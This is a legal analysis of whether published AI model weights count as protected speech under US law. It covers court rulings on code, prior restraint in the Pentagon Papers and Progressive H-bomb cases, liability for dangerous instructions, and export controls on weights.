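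In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, refused the injunction by two votes to one. According to Justia's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), it based its decision on requirements that don't depend on who is right about the law, and it did not decide whether the files were speech. The majority found that the government's interest in security outweighed the company's interest in publishing at once, because nobody could recall the files if a court later decided that the company should not have released them.

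Judge Edith Jones dissented. According to Weinberg's *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting*, she examined the government's security claim and found it sorely lacking. The Fifth Circuit (2017) then declined to rehear the case before all its judges. Dissenting in *Defense Distributed v. United States*, some of the judges protested that the company had been "effectively muzzled for over three years" without any ruling on its rights.

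This decision is probably a greater threat to AI developers than *Corley*. The government kept the files offline for years without winning, or even fully arguing, the question of whether they were speech. Weights lose much of their value within months as better models appear, so a developer who lost at this early stage might have little reason to continue the case.

The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued to stop the change, and their challenge to the final rules reached the Ninth Circuit as *Washington v. United States Department of State* (2021). The states lost because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to take an item off the Munitions List. The judges applied no First Amendment test, so the ruling does not settle whether such files are speech, although people sometimes count it as a victory for code.

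### The Third Circuit's test

Also in 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed challenged the law. On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote the opinion.

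Krause agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that judges cannot assume it does, because all code is functional. Whoever claims the protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment protection. She told judges to consider five matters:

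- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- the purpose for which it operates;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score. She reasoned that writing or playing music is always expressive, while a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She also adopted Kerr's bank-robbery objection to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning.

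Krause never applied the five factors to the gun files. In its complaint, the company had listed file formats and asserted that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter," but it did not explain which files the law covered or what they conveyed to anyone. The trial judge offered the company a chance to add those details, and it declined. The decision therefore gives little idea of how much evidence a publisher needs, or what happens when the factors conflict.

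A publisher of code can lose a First Amendment case at an earlier stage in the Third Circuit than in the Sixth. Courts in the Sixth Circuit accept that source code is speech and consider what it does when they examine the government's reasons for restricting it. In the Third Circuit, a court looks at what the code does first, to decide whether the First Amendment covers it. If the court decides it doesn't, the government does not have to prove under that amendment that the code is dangerous or that a narrower law would fail.

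Observers disagree about who gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that it had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, called the test a new obstacle. The Third Circuit had never before held that code could be speech, so the ruling helped programmers who publish readable code there. But for weights, the journal article's view seems more accurate, because the developer of an AI model must now begin by proving that a file of decimals is expressive.

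Two weeks after the decision, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the same test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, another case about gun files, and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts, according to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The petition, filed in August, asked the Supreme Court to take the New Jersey case. The Florida plaintiffs have since filed CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against the San Francisco city attorney and California's attorney general.

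The petition argues that the Third Circuit departed from a consensus among the appeals courts. Its decision does conflict with the Sixth Circuit's, as Krause acknowledged, but the wider consensus is weaker than the petition suggests. The government conceded the point in Huang's case, so the D.C. Circuit didn't have to decide it, and the Second Circuit had held in *Vartuli* that some software output isn't protected speech.

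New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the justices asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. At the start of December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The request shows some interest in the case, though perhaps not in the question about code, because the petition also raises a dispute between the Fifth and Third Circuits over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. The justices could take the case to settle only that dispute.

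### Data and video games

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2011 are more encouraging for developers, though neither was about software as such. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing drugs. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." A developer might argue that if a table of prescriptions is speech, so is a table of numbers that a computer has derived from human writing.

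Defense Distributed made a similar argument about its files. Krause answered that Kennedy's sentence in *Sorrell* was not part of the holding. The Court had assumed that the records might be a "mere commodity," and had struck the law down because Vermont was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. Her reading is right, because Kennedy wrote only that there was a "strong argument" for treating the records as speech. *Sorrell* would help a developer most if the government singled out certain models for the opinions in their output, and much less if it banned every model that can write working cyberattacks.

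Krause preferred to compare code with navigational charts. In a 1991 case about a book on wild mushrooms, the Ninth Circuit described an aeronautical chart as a technical tool, more like a compass than a book. Krause's comparison is useful, but she may have stretched it. In the chart cases, people sued publishers over errors that had caused accidents. Making a publisher pay for a chart that omits a mountain is different from forbidding anyone to publish accurate charts, and few judges would say that the First Amendment had no bearing on a general ban on maps.

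The video game case, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, concerned a California law against selling or renting violent games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and also through the player's own choices. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law 7–2. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm.

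A game disc consists largely of code and data that no customer could read, but this made no difference to the result in *Brown*. The case is therefore good authority that an unreadable file can have full First Amendment protection because of what people experience when they run it. It also shows how much evidence the government would need to defend a law on weights if a court decided that the law was really about the content of the model's answers.

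A language model differs from a video game in that its developer has written none of its answers. Writers and artists create a game's dialogue, plot and scenery before anyone buys it, and players choose among possibilities that those people designed. A court could therefore protect a game as its makers' work and still see a model as closer to the software they used to make the game.

### What judges have said about AI

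*Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court decision that Paradis relies on, concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated the companies' choices as expressive, but several justices had doubts about whether automated choices are. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, collects the relevant passages.

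Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a company's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove hateful posts, and let a language model decide what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar question about algorithms whose decisions even their programmers don't understand. Kagan noted that she was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave, without any standards of the company's own.

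Hyperdimensional counts eight of the nine justices as skeptical to some degree. That seems too high, since Kagan and the justices who joined her footnote only set a question aside, and Barrett and Alito raised questions without answering them. Still, four justices volunteered doubts that an AI system's decisions are anybody's speech, and those doubts count against a developer who claims to speak through a model that strangers will run.

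In *Moody*, the Court also sent both cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on the best-known feeds and had not considered everything else the laws covered. A developer who challenged an entire law on weights would likewise have to address all its applications, including those to specialized biological models and to files that nobody uses for research. This can take years. In the Florida case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2026) denied summary judgment in June 2026, five years after it first blocked parts of the law.

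A trial judge has since used Barrett's questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the company's chatbots. The company compared its product to video games and other protected media. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and said she was not prepared to hold that they were at that stage. She let most of the lawsuit proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The case settled before any appeals court reviewed her ruling, which does not bind other judges. It may still persuade some of them in a case about weights, because ordinary conversation looks far more like speech than a weights file does.

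### Applying the tests to weights

None of these rulings concerned model weights. A judge would have to apply tests designed for other kinds of files, and the result would depend heavily on where the developer sued.

In the Second Circuit, the developer would have a fair chance of showing that weights are speech. Judge Newman considered whether a file can convey information to a person, however difficult it is to read. But he had evidence that programmers read object code, and the developer would need comparable evidence that researchers learn from weights. Even if weights are speech, the court would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what the model makes a computer do. The developer's best argument would be that a ban suppresses far more than the order against Corley, which stopped one program with one use.

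Weights act less directly than DeCSS but more directly than the gun files. Defense Distributed stresses that its files don't run themselves, and that making a gun takes a printer, materials and human judgment. Weights don't run themselves either, but free software can load them with a single command, after which the model works as quickly as DeCSS did. A cyberattack may require very little human judgment after the download, but someone making a biological weapon still has to understand the instructions, obtain materials and do laboratory work.

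In the Third Circuit, the developer would have to go through the five factors:

| Factor | In favor of protection | Against protection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Researchers can study the file with special software | Nobody wrote the numbers, and nobody can read them unaided |
| Use in context | Some people test the developer's claims or examine how the model works | Most people load the file and put the model to work |
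| Who communicates with whom | Scientists send models to one another to share findings | The file goes into a computer, and the developer does not write the answers |
| Purpose | A release can support a paper or make a political point | Most releases supply a working tool |
| What it communicates | Users can draw out information on countless subjects | The numbers carry no particular message from the developer |

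For a company that releases a chatbot to the public, most of these factors weigh against protection. The last factor is the closest call, because a language model conveys information when someone runs it. A judge who emphasized that would lean toward *Brown*, while one who emphasized the lack of an author would follow Conway. A laboratory that publishes a small model with a paper so that others can repeat its experiments has a good claim to protection based on use, audience and purpose, even though its file is as unreadable as the chatbot's.

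The developer's lawyers would therefore want sworn statements from researchers about what they learn from published weights, like those Daniel Bernstein's lawyers gathered from cryptographers. Defense Distributed lost partly because it refused to provide that kind of detail. If the statements persuaded a judge that the First Amendment covers the file, the developer could still lose, but the government would have to show that the danger was real and that its rule was a suitable response.

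## When a court may stop publication of dangerous technical information

Even if a court accepted that publishing a model's weights is speech, the government could still try to stop it. The government would need the strongest evidence of danger if it asked a judge to block a particular publication in advance. It sought such orders in the two leading national security cases, both in the 1970s. It lost the first, over a secret history of the Vietnam War. It won the second, over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case six months later when somebody else published much the same information.

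### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were publishing parts of a classified government study of American policy in Vietnam, and the government sued to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), on June 26 and ruled 6–3 for the newspapers four days later. The brief unsigned opinion holds only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a halt to publication. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the standards that lawyers now quote come from those opinions.

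Justice Potter Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest. He still voted for the newspapers, because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

Justice William Brennan was stricter. He objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could," "might" or "may" do harm. Before a judge issued even a temporary order, he wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to the loss of a troopship at sea. He was willing to suppose that the government might suppress information in peacetime if it would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust," but nobody had alleged that publishing a history of the war would do that.

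Both Stewart's test and Brennan's depend on how certain the harm is as well as how severe. People who fear open-weight models often focus on expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose publishing a model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll would be a thousand deaths, which would justify very expensive precautions in most fields. But the government would fail both tests because the attack would still be very unlikely.

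The Supreme Court has sometimes used a more flexible formula. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), which concerned a ban on reporting a murder case, it asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability," justified the restraint. Under that formula, a small chance of an enormous disaster could weigh heavily in favor of a restraint. But the Court struck down the ban, and it has never used the formula to approve an order against publishing technical information.

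Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case also cared about what Congress had authorized. Justice Byron White was confident that publishing the documents would do substantial damage, but he would not allow an injunction without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization." Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to outlaw this kind of publication. Stewart noted that courts would have to consider any specific law that allowed suits to stop publication. The three dissenters would have deferred to the President even without such a law. Six of the nine justices therefore left some room for an injunction under a statute, and the Atomic Energy Act already authorized such injunctions.

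Justice John Harlan, writing for the dissenters, thought a judge should ask only whether the subject fell within the President's power over foreign relations and whether the head of the responsible department had personally decided that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. The Energy Department's current rule on private information, which requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, would have largely satisfied him. It would have done little to satisfy Brennan, who insisted that judges examine the evidence themselves.

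Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" and would have to meet Stewart's standard. They treat licenses for releasing models as administrative prior restraints, which courts judge largely by their procedures. If weights are speech, a law making them secret from creation looks more like the classification scheme than a licensing system. A government with enough time would therefore do better to set up a licensing system than to classify weights or seek an injunction against each model.

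### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He had no security clearance. He used public sources, visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was writing. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned the article to show that official secrecy did not work and kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons.

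On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the department a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data, as Judge Robert Warren recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). They telephoned the editors on March 1 and met them the next day. An assistant secretary said the department did not want to stop the whole article, and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The editors declined. Their lawyer said they would publish unless a court promptly stopped them, so the government sued on March 8 and got a temporary order blocking publication the next day.

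The government admitted that some of Morland's information was public, and it did not claim that he had stolen anything or seen classified papers. But it said that the article also contained core information that nobody had published. It also claimed the power to censor information from public sources once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, government lawyers added in a footnote that any part Morland had worked out for himself was Restricted Data too.

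Warren decided the matter on sworn written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned that the article would help hydrogen bombs spread. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. On the other side, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory said that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at another government laboratory, also disputed the official account.

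The court kept the most important statements secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because that would have meant signing agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and saw the evidence, but could not tell their clients what was in it. An AI developer could easily face the same choice, since the government would be very unlikely to put the results of a weapons test in a public file.

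### Warren's reasons

Warren granted the injunction on March 26. He conceded that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by sparing it some dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary idea about chain reactions for about a year. Twenty-six years after the first American explosion, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. The magazine's side had argued that other countries would get it sooner or later. Warren replied that delay can matter a great deal, as it did when Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War.

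Judge Warren gave three reasons for treating the Progressive article differently from the Pentagon Papers. First, he wrote, the Pentagon Papers were historical, while the article contained technical information about a current weapon. Second, he said the government had shown no real danger in 1971 beyond embarrassment. Third, he pointed to a specific statute that Congress had passed, which the government had lacked in 1971. The second reason misdescribes the 1971 opinions, since Justices White and Stewart both expected real harm. The third is by far the strongest, because White and Justice Marshall had emphasized that Congress had not authorized such injunctions.

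Warren also thought the magazine would lose little. It could criticize government secrecy without the technical passages, and he saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy.

He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk." A wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but later judges could correct it, whereas a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, the exception that Chief Justice Hughes had recognized in *Near v. Minnesota*, and added that modern war might come without warning.

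The opinion is least convincing where it applies Stewart's test. Warren found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation and "could materially reduce" the time some countries needed. He then found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage," but gave no further evidence to justify changing "could" to "will." A country that saved a year or two would still have had to build the bomb, so the damage was not immediate in the way the loss of a troopship is.

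The argument from disparity of risk also has no natural limit. If a judge compares only the harm from each possible mistake, a terrible enough alleged disaster could justify stopping any publication, however unlikely the disaster is. This reasoning would strongly favor the government in a case about a powerful AI model, so a court would have good reason to require evidence of how likely the disaster is.

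### What the editors had reason to believe

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government also had to show that the defendants had "reason to believe" the data would be used to do harm. The editor, Erwin Knoll, swore that he was "totally convinced" the article would benefit the country. Warren nonetheless found this requirement satisfied, and his main explanation was that not all the information was available to the public.

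Zhang and Henderson are right that Judge Warren more or less inferred from the article's harmfulness that the editors had reason to believe publication would help foreign nations. But his findings also include a better basis for that conclusion. Officials had twice told the editors before the suit that publication would have this effect. Knoll, the magazine's editor, could sincerely disagree with them and still have had reason to believe it.

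Neither basis quite fits the statute's words "will be utilized," because neither identifies anyone who would use the data. The government told Warren that it did not have to prove the information would be used against the United States. If later judges agreed, a developer could satisfy this part of the offense merely by publishing after receiving an official letter.

### When is a secret already public?

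The magazine relied on *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 Second Circuit case. Heine had used magazines, catalogs, trade exhibits and conversations to compile reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry. The court threw out his espionage conviction because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same facts. The government answered with a 1975 appeals court decision, which held that leaked secrets do not become public until officials release them. It also cited a judge's statement in another case that an expert's ability to piece facts together does not put the result in the public domain.

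Warren sided with the government. He reasoned that Morland had needed skill to recognize which facts mattered and to ask the right questions, even where those facts were public. Warren compared him to G. I. Taylor, the British physicist who had the skill to calculate the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine.

In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found two detailed reports on hydrogen weapons in the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake. After hearing the argument in closed court on June 12, he refused the request three days later, ruling that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain.

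The House Committee on Government Operations later found no general rule in the cases for when information counts as public. Official publication is usually enough. Disclosure short of that probably is not, unless so many people know the information that keeping it secret is pointless. Public knowledge of the parts does not necessarily count as public knowledge of the whole.

This part of the case is probably the most useful to a government worried about AI, because a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had learned only from public text. The government would still have to show that the model produces the dangerous combination and that a determined reader could not already find that combination in one place.

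### The appeal and the letter

The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, and had predicted similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. On the day of the injunction, Warren offered the two sides mediation as an alternative, with a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine refused. According to the *Press*, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer said the editors would not bargain over their First Amendment rights, and Warren said he had hoped to avoid "a dangerous precedent."

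The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, refused to speed up the appeal. In July the Supreme Court also declined to order a faster hearing, because the magazine had lost any right to one through its own delays. Two justices dissented. The appeals judges heard argument on September 13.

By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, had written a long letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The House Committee on Government Operations said the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. On September 15 the government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter. The government did not know that *The Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, also had a copy, and that paper published it the next day.

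The government dropped both cases on September 17. According to the newspaper report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, the government asked the trial court to keep protecting the secret filings, some of which it called more sensitive than the article. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the case without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue, and the Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute.

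### What one trial ruling is worth

Warren's ruling, like the trial rulings in the encryption cases, does not bind other judges. It was also preliminary, so he had to decide only whether the government was likely to win. He ruled eighteen days after the government sued. He expected the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but no higher court did.

The House Committee on Government Operations called the value of Warren's *Progressive* opinion as precedent "unclear." That is more accurate than Parker's (2009) statement in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions on classification. Parker's statement is true only in the loose sense that lawyers can cite the opinion. The committee also observed that Warren never expressly discussed whether information can be secret from birth, though he arguably accepted the idea.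 People usually cite the opinion for that doctrine, but it contains no careful defense of it.

The case is better evidence of how such a dispute would go in practice. A conscientious judge, warned by cabinet secretaries and dealing with information about a weapon of mass destruction, chose to stop publication before settling the legal questions. The magazine withheld the article for six months under a provisional ruling.

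The lawsuit itself also revealed information. Officials normally refuse to confirm or deny what outsiders write about weapon design, but in this case the Secretary of Defense swore publicly that Morland had correctly described the basic principles. Scientists at the government's own laboratories complained that this statement was itself a breach of security. A suit over weights would similarly reveal that a particular model can do something terrible, and anyone who already had a copy would know what to look for.

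Energy Department witnesses told Congress in 1980 that the Act had been effective. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the government had failed to suppress anything. He asked whether the threat of using the law was now a more powerful weapon than the law itself, and the department's deputy general counsel said this "may very well be true." Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, argued at the same hearings that the government should have to prove direct and immediate harm, not merely that the information belonged to a restricted subject.

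### Later decisions on both sides

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) strengthened publishers' position. During a teachers' pay dispute in Pennsylvania, someone illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials. A radio host who had played no part in making the recording aired it, and the officials sued him for damages. The Supreme Court ruled for the host, 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, rather than silence a law-abiding person who later obtains the information.

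A developer could similarly argue that the government should punish people who misuse a model, not the publisher. That argument has force when the misuse is an ordinary crime, but much less when a single misuse could kill thousands. *Bartnicki* might also help a website that innocently received leaked weights. The help would be limited because Stevens left open how the rule applies to trade secrets, and two of the six justices in the majority joined on narrow grounds, partly because one official on the tape had talked about violence.

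The government has done better in other cases, especially when it relies on predictions about national security. The clearest example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned teaching peaceful methods to terrorist groups. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the State Department's judgment that even harmless training could free a group's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. He wrote that the government may act preventively, without hard proof, a much lower standard than Brennan's requirement that harm be inevitable.

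But the law in that case covered only help given to, or coordinated with, groups that people knew were terrorist organizations. Roberts stressed that Americans could still say what they liked independently, even in support of those groups. Uploading a model for everyone is much closer to independent publication. The law would clearly cover a developer who privately gave the same file to a listed group and helped it use the model.

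*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably the more important case for a general law on weights. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the video app, which had about 170 million users in the United States, or lose the American services needed to distribute it. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to keep a foreign adversary from collecting Americans' data. When the challengers objected that nobody had shown China using the app this way, the justices answered that Congress could act on a reasonable inference about what China might do.

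If a court viewed a ban on publishing large models in the same way, the government might not have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. It would need substantial evidence of a serious danger and a reasonably well-fitted rule, not proof of certain disaster. But the comparison is limited because TikTok could have kept operating under a new owner, while a change of ownership would not let a developer publish a forbidden file. The Court also relied heavily on foreign control and warned that its reasoning was narrow. And the danger it accepted was data collection, which has little to do with what people say on the app, whereas a model that can produce instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous because of what those instructions contain.

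### Punishing instructions after the harm

Justice White pointed out in 1971 that the government could still prosecute the newspapers if it failed to get an injunction. Publishers of dangerous instructions have less protection against later punishment than against injunctions, but courts and Congress have usually made punishment depend on the publisher's intent.

The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin sold by mail. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, held that the First Amendment did not block the suit, and Paladin settled in 1999.

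To get an early ruling on the law, Paladin made the unusual concession that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders and had known that they would. The court suggested that the First Amendment might bar a suit against a publisher that could merely foresee that somebody would misuse its information. Most AI developers forbid criminal use and train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so *Rice* gives little support for suing them over an ordinary release.

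In 1999 Congress passed a criminal statute with similar limits, section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It prohibits teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make or use them, if the speaker intends the information to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is twenty years. Prosecutors may fail to win a conviction even when the speaker spoke in person. In 2007 a jury could not agree on a verdict against the activist Rodney Coronado, who had explained to a San Diego audience how he had made a firebomb. He later pleaded guilty.

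The statute might apply to somebody who trained a model to give advice on biological weapons and posted it for people planning attacks. It would not apply to a company that released a general-purpose model that others misused against its wishes. The Atomic Energy Act is unusual in punishing an outsider who has only "reason to believe" that harm will follow. Extending this weaker requirement to all dangerous weights would depart from how American law treats most other instructions, including those for making nerve gas.

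Liability after the fact also works badly against the largest dangers. A developer may lack the money to compensate the victims of an epidemic, and a prison sentence does not stop the epidemic. Yet Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right tool, and suggest concentrating on later points in the process. This approach has a long record with nuclear weapons, since the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on monitoring nuclear material rather than suppressing knowledge.

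### An H-bomb article and a set of weights

The order against Morland's article could be fairly specific because Warren could read the article, compare it with the public literature and block only the secret passages. A judge can't make that comparison by reading a weights file, and would have to rely on government tests of the model. Because nobody can reliably cut the dangerous part out of the file, the order would have to cover all of it. The closest equivalent of the Energy Department's offer to rewrite the article would be to let the developer retrain the model and test it again, though users might later restore what the retraining had suppressed.

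The government might be better able to show immediate harm from some models than it was in its case against Morland. His readers would have needed years, a large industry and nuclear material before they could harm anyone. A model that can break into computer networks could be doing so within an hour of its release, and a model that gives advice on pathogens would fall between the two.

The certainty of harm is harder to compare. Only a few governments could have used Morland's article, and Warren could not say which of them would. Millions of people might download a model, so somebody will almost certainly misuse it. But Stewart's test requires the same harm to be both sure and grave. Thousands of extra fraud attempts may be sure to follow a release and still not justify an injunction, while a mass killing would be grave enough but is too uncertain. Tests can show that a model can help with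 an attack, but they reveal much less about whether anybody with the other necessary skills will carry one out.

The difference in lawful uses helps the developer most. Warren could believe that the public lost almost nothing when he kept a few technical passages out of a political magazine. An order against a general-purpose model would also block all its harmless uses. Access to a comparable closed model would reduce that loss, but would not help a scientist who needs to study the weights or a hospital that can't send patients' records to an outside company.

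The government's best case for an injunction would therefore be quite narrow. Suppose that testers watched a model repeatedly break into the control systems of power plants through flaws that the operators could repair in six weeks. The threat would be specific and imminent, the evidence would come from what the model had done, and a six-week order would place little burden on its lawful users. A model is unlikely to come much closer to Hughes's example of the troopship. Nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, so an order against a model that designs one might have to last for years, based on evidence that was less certain from the start.

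## Whether existing export law reaches weights

Six of the nine justices in the Pentagon Papers case left some room for an injunction if Congress had authorized one. The Atomic Energy Act authorizes injunctions only for nuclear information. For other dangerous models, the existing statute most likely to apply is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the Commerce Department's export rules. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the act as central to the effort to keep American AI from strengthening foreign militaries and economies. In June 2026 the department used its export rules against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide. The rules could probably stop a company from selling secret weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but they are much less likely to stop it from releasing the weights to everyone, because the rules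 exclude most published material.

### When handing over a file is an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) work mainly through a control list. Officials ask whether an item is on the list, where it is going and who will use it. An unlisted item can usually go to most countries without a license. But the Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. The department has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

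The regulations cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. That seems right, though the definition covers information needed to develop or use an item, which fits a blueprint better than weights, since weights are most of the machine itself. If the control list doesn't mention models, a company could fairly ask which controlled item its weights help anyone develop or use.

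Sending an item out of the country is an export. Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone shares the technology with them in speech or writing.

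The deemed export rule does not cover object code. A company can let a visiting engineer from India run its compiled program in California, but it may need a license to show her the source code. If a court classed weights as object code, the company could give her the weights file too, although emailing it to Bangalore would still be an export.

For AI companies, this classification could decide who is allowed to work on a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70 percent. The deemed export rule would affect fewer people, because many of them have become citizens or permanent residents, but it could still exclude a substantial part of a laboratory's staff from working on its models.

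### The published exclusion

Posting weights on a public website makes them available in nearly every country at once. That would be a very large export if the EAR applied, but section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published material. Unclassified technology or software counts as published when someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and the section lists posting on a public website as one way to do so.

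The terms of release therefore affect whether weights count as published. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the files. An American model released on those terms would easily count as published. A developer who sends weights only to approved researchers, and forbids them to share the file, has probably not published the weights.

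Commerce wrote this exclusion and can narrow it. The regulations already control some published encryption software unless it meets certain conditions. Since 2020 they have also controlled files posted online that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer, similar to those Defense Distributed publishes. The department could try to add another exception for model weights. It would then have to defend the change under the First Amendment, and perhaps also show that Congress authorized it.

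The exclusion covers only unclassified material, so if Congress made certain weights secret from creation, a developer could no longer avoid export control by publishing them. But the secrecy would have to come from another law, because the EAR don't classify anything.

### The weights rule of January 2025

The government has put model weights on the control list only once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports country by country. The rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so Commerce had classified weights as technology, not object code. Companies would have needed a license to export these weights to much of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United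 States and close allies.

The category did not apply to published weights, however large the model. A company might have needed permission to send a model above the threshold to one customer in India, but not to upload the same file for the whole world. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong named after this problem, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered it even without the exemption.

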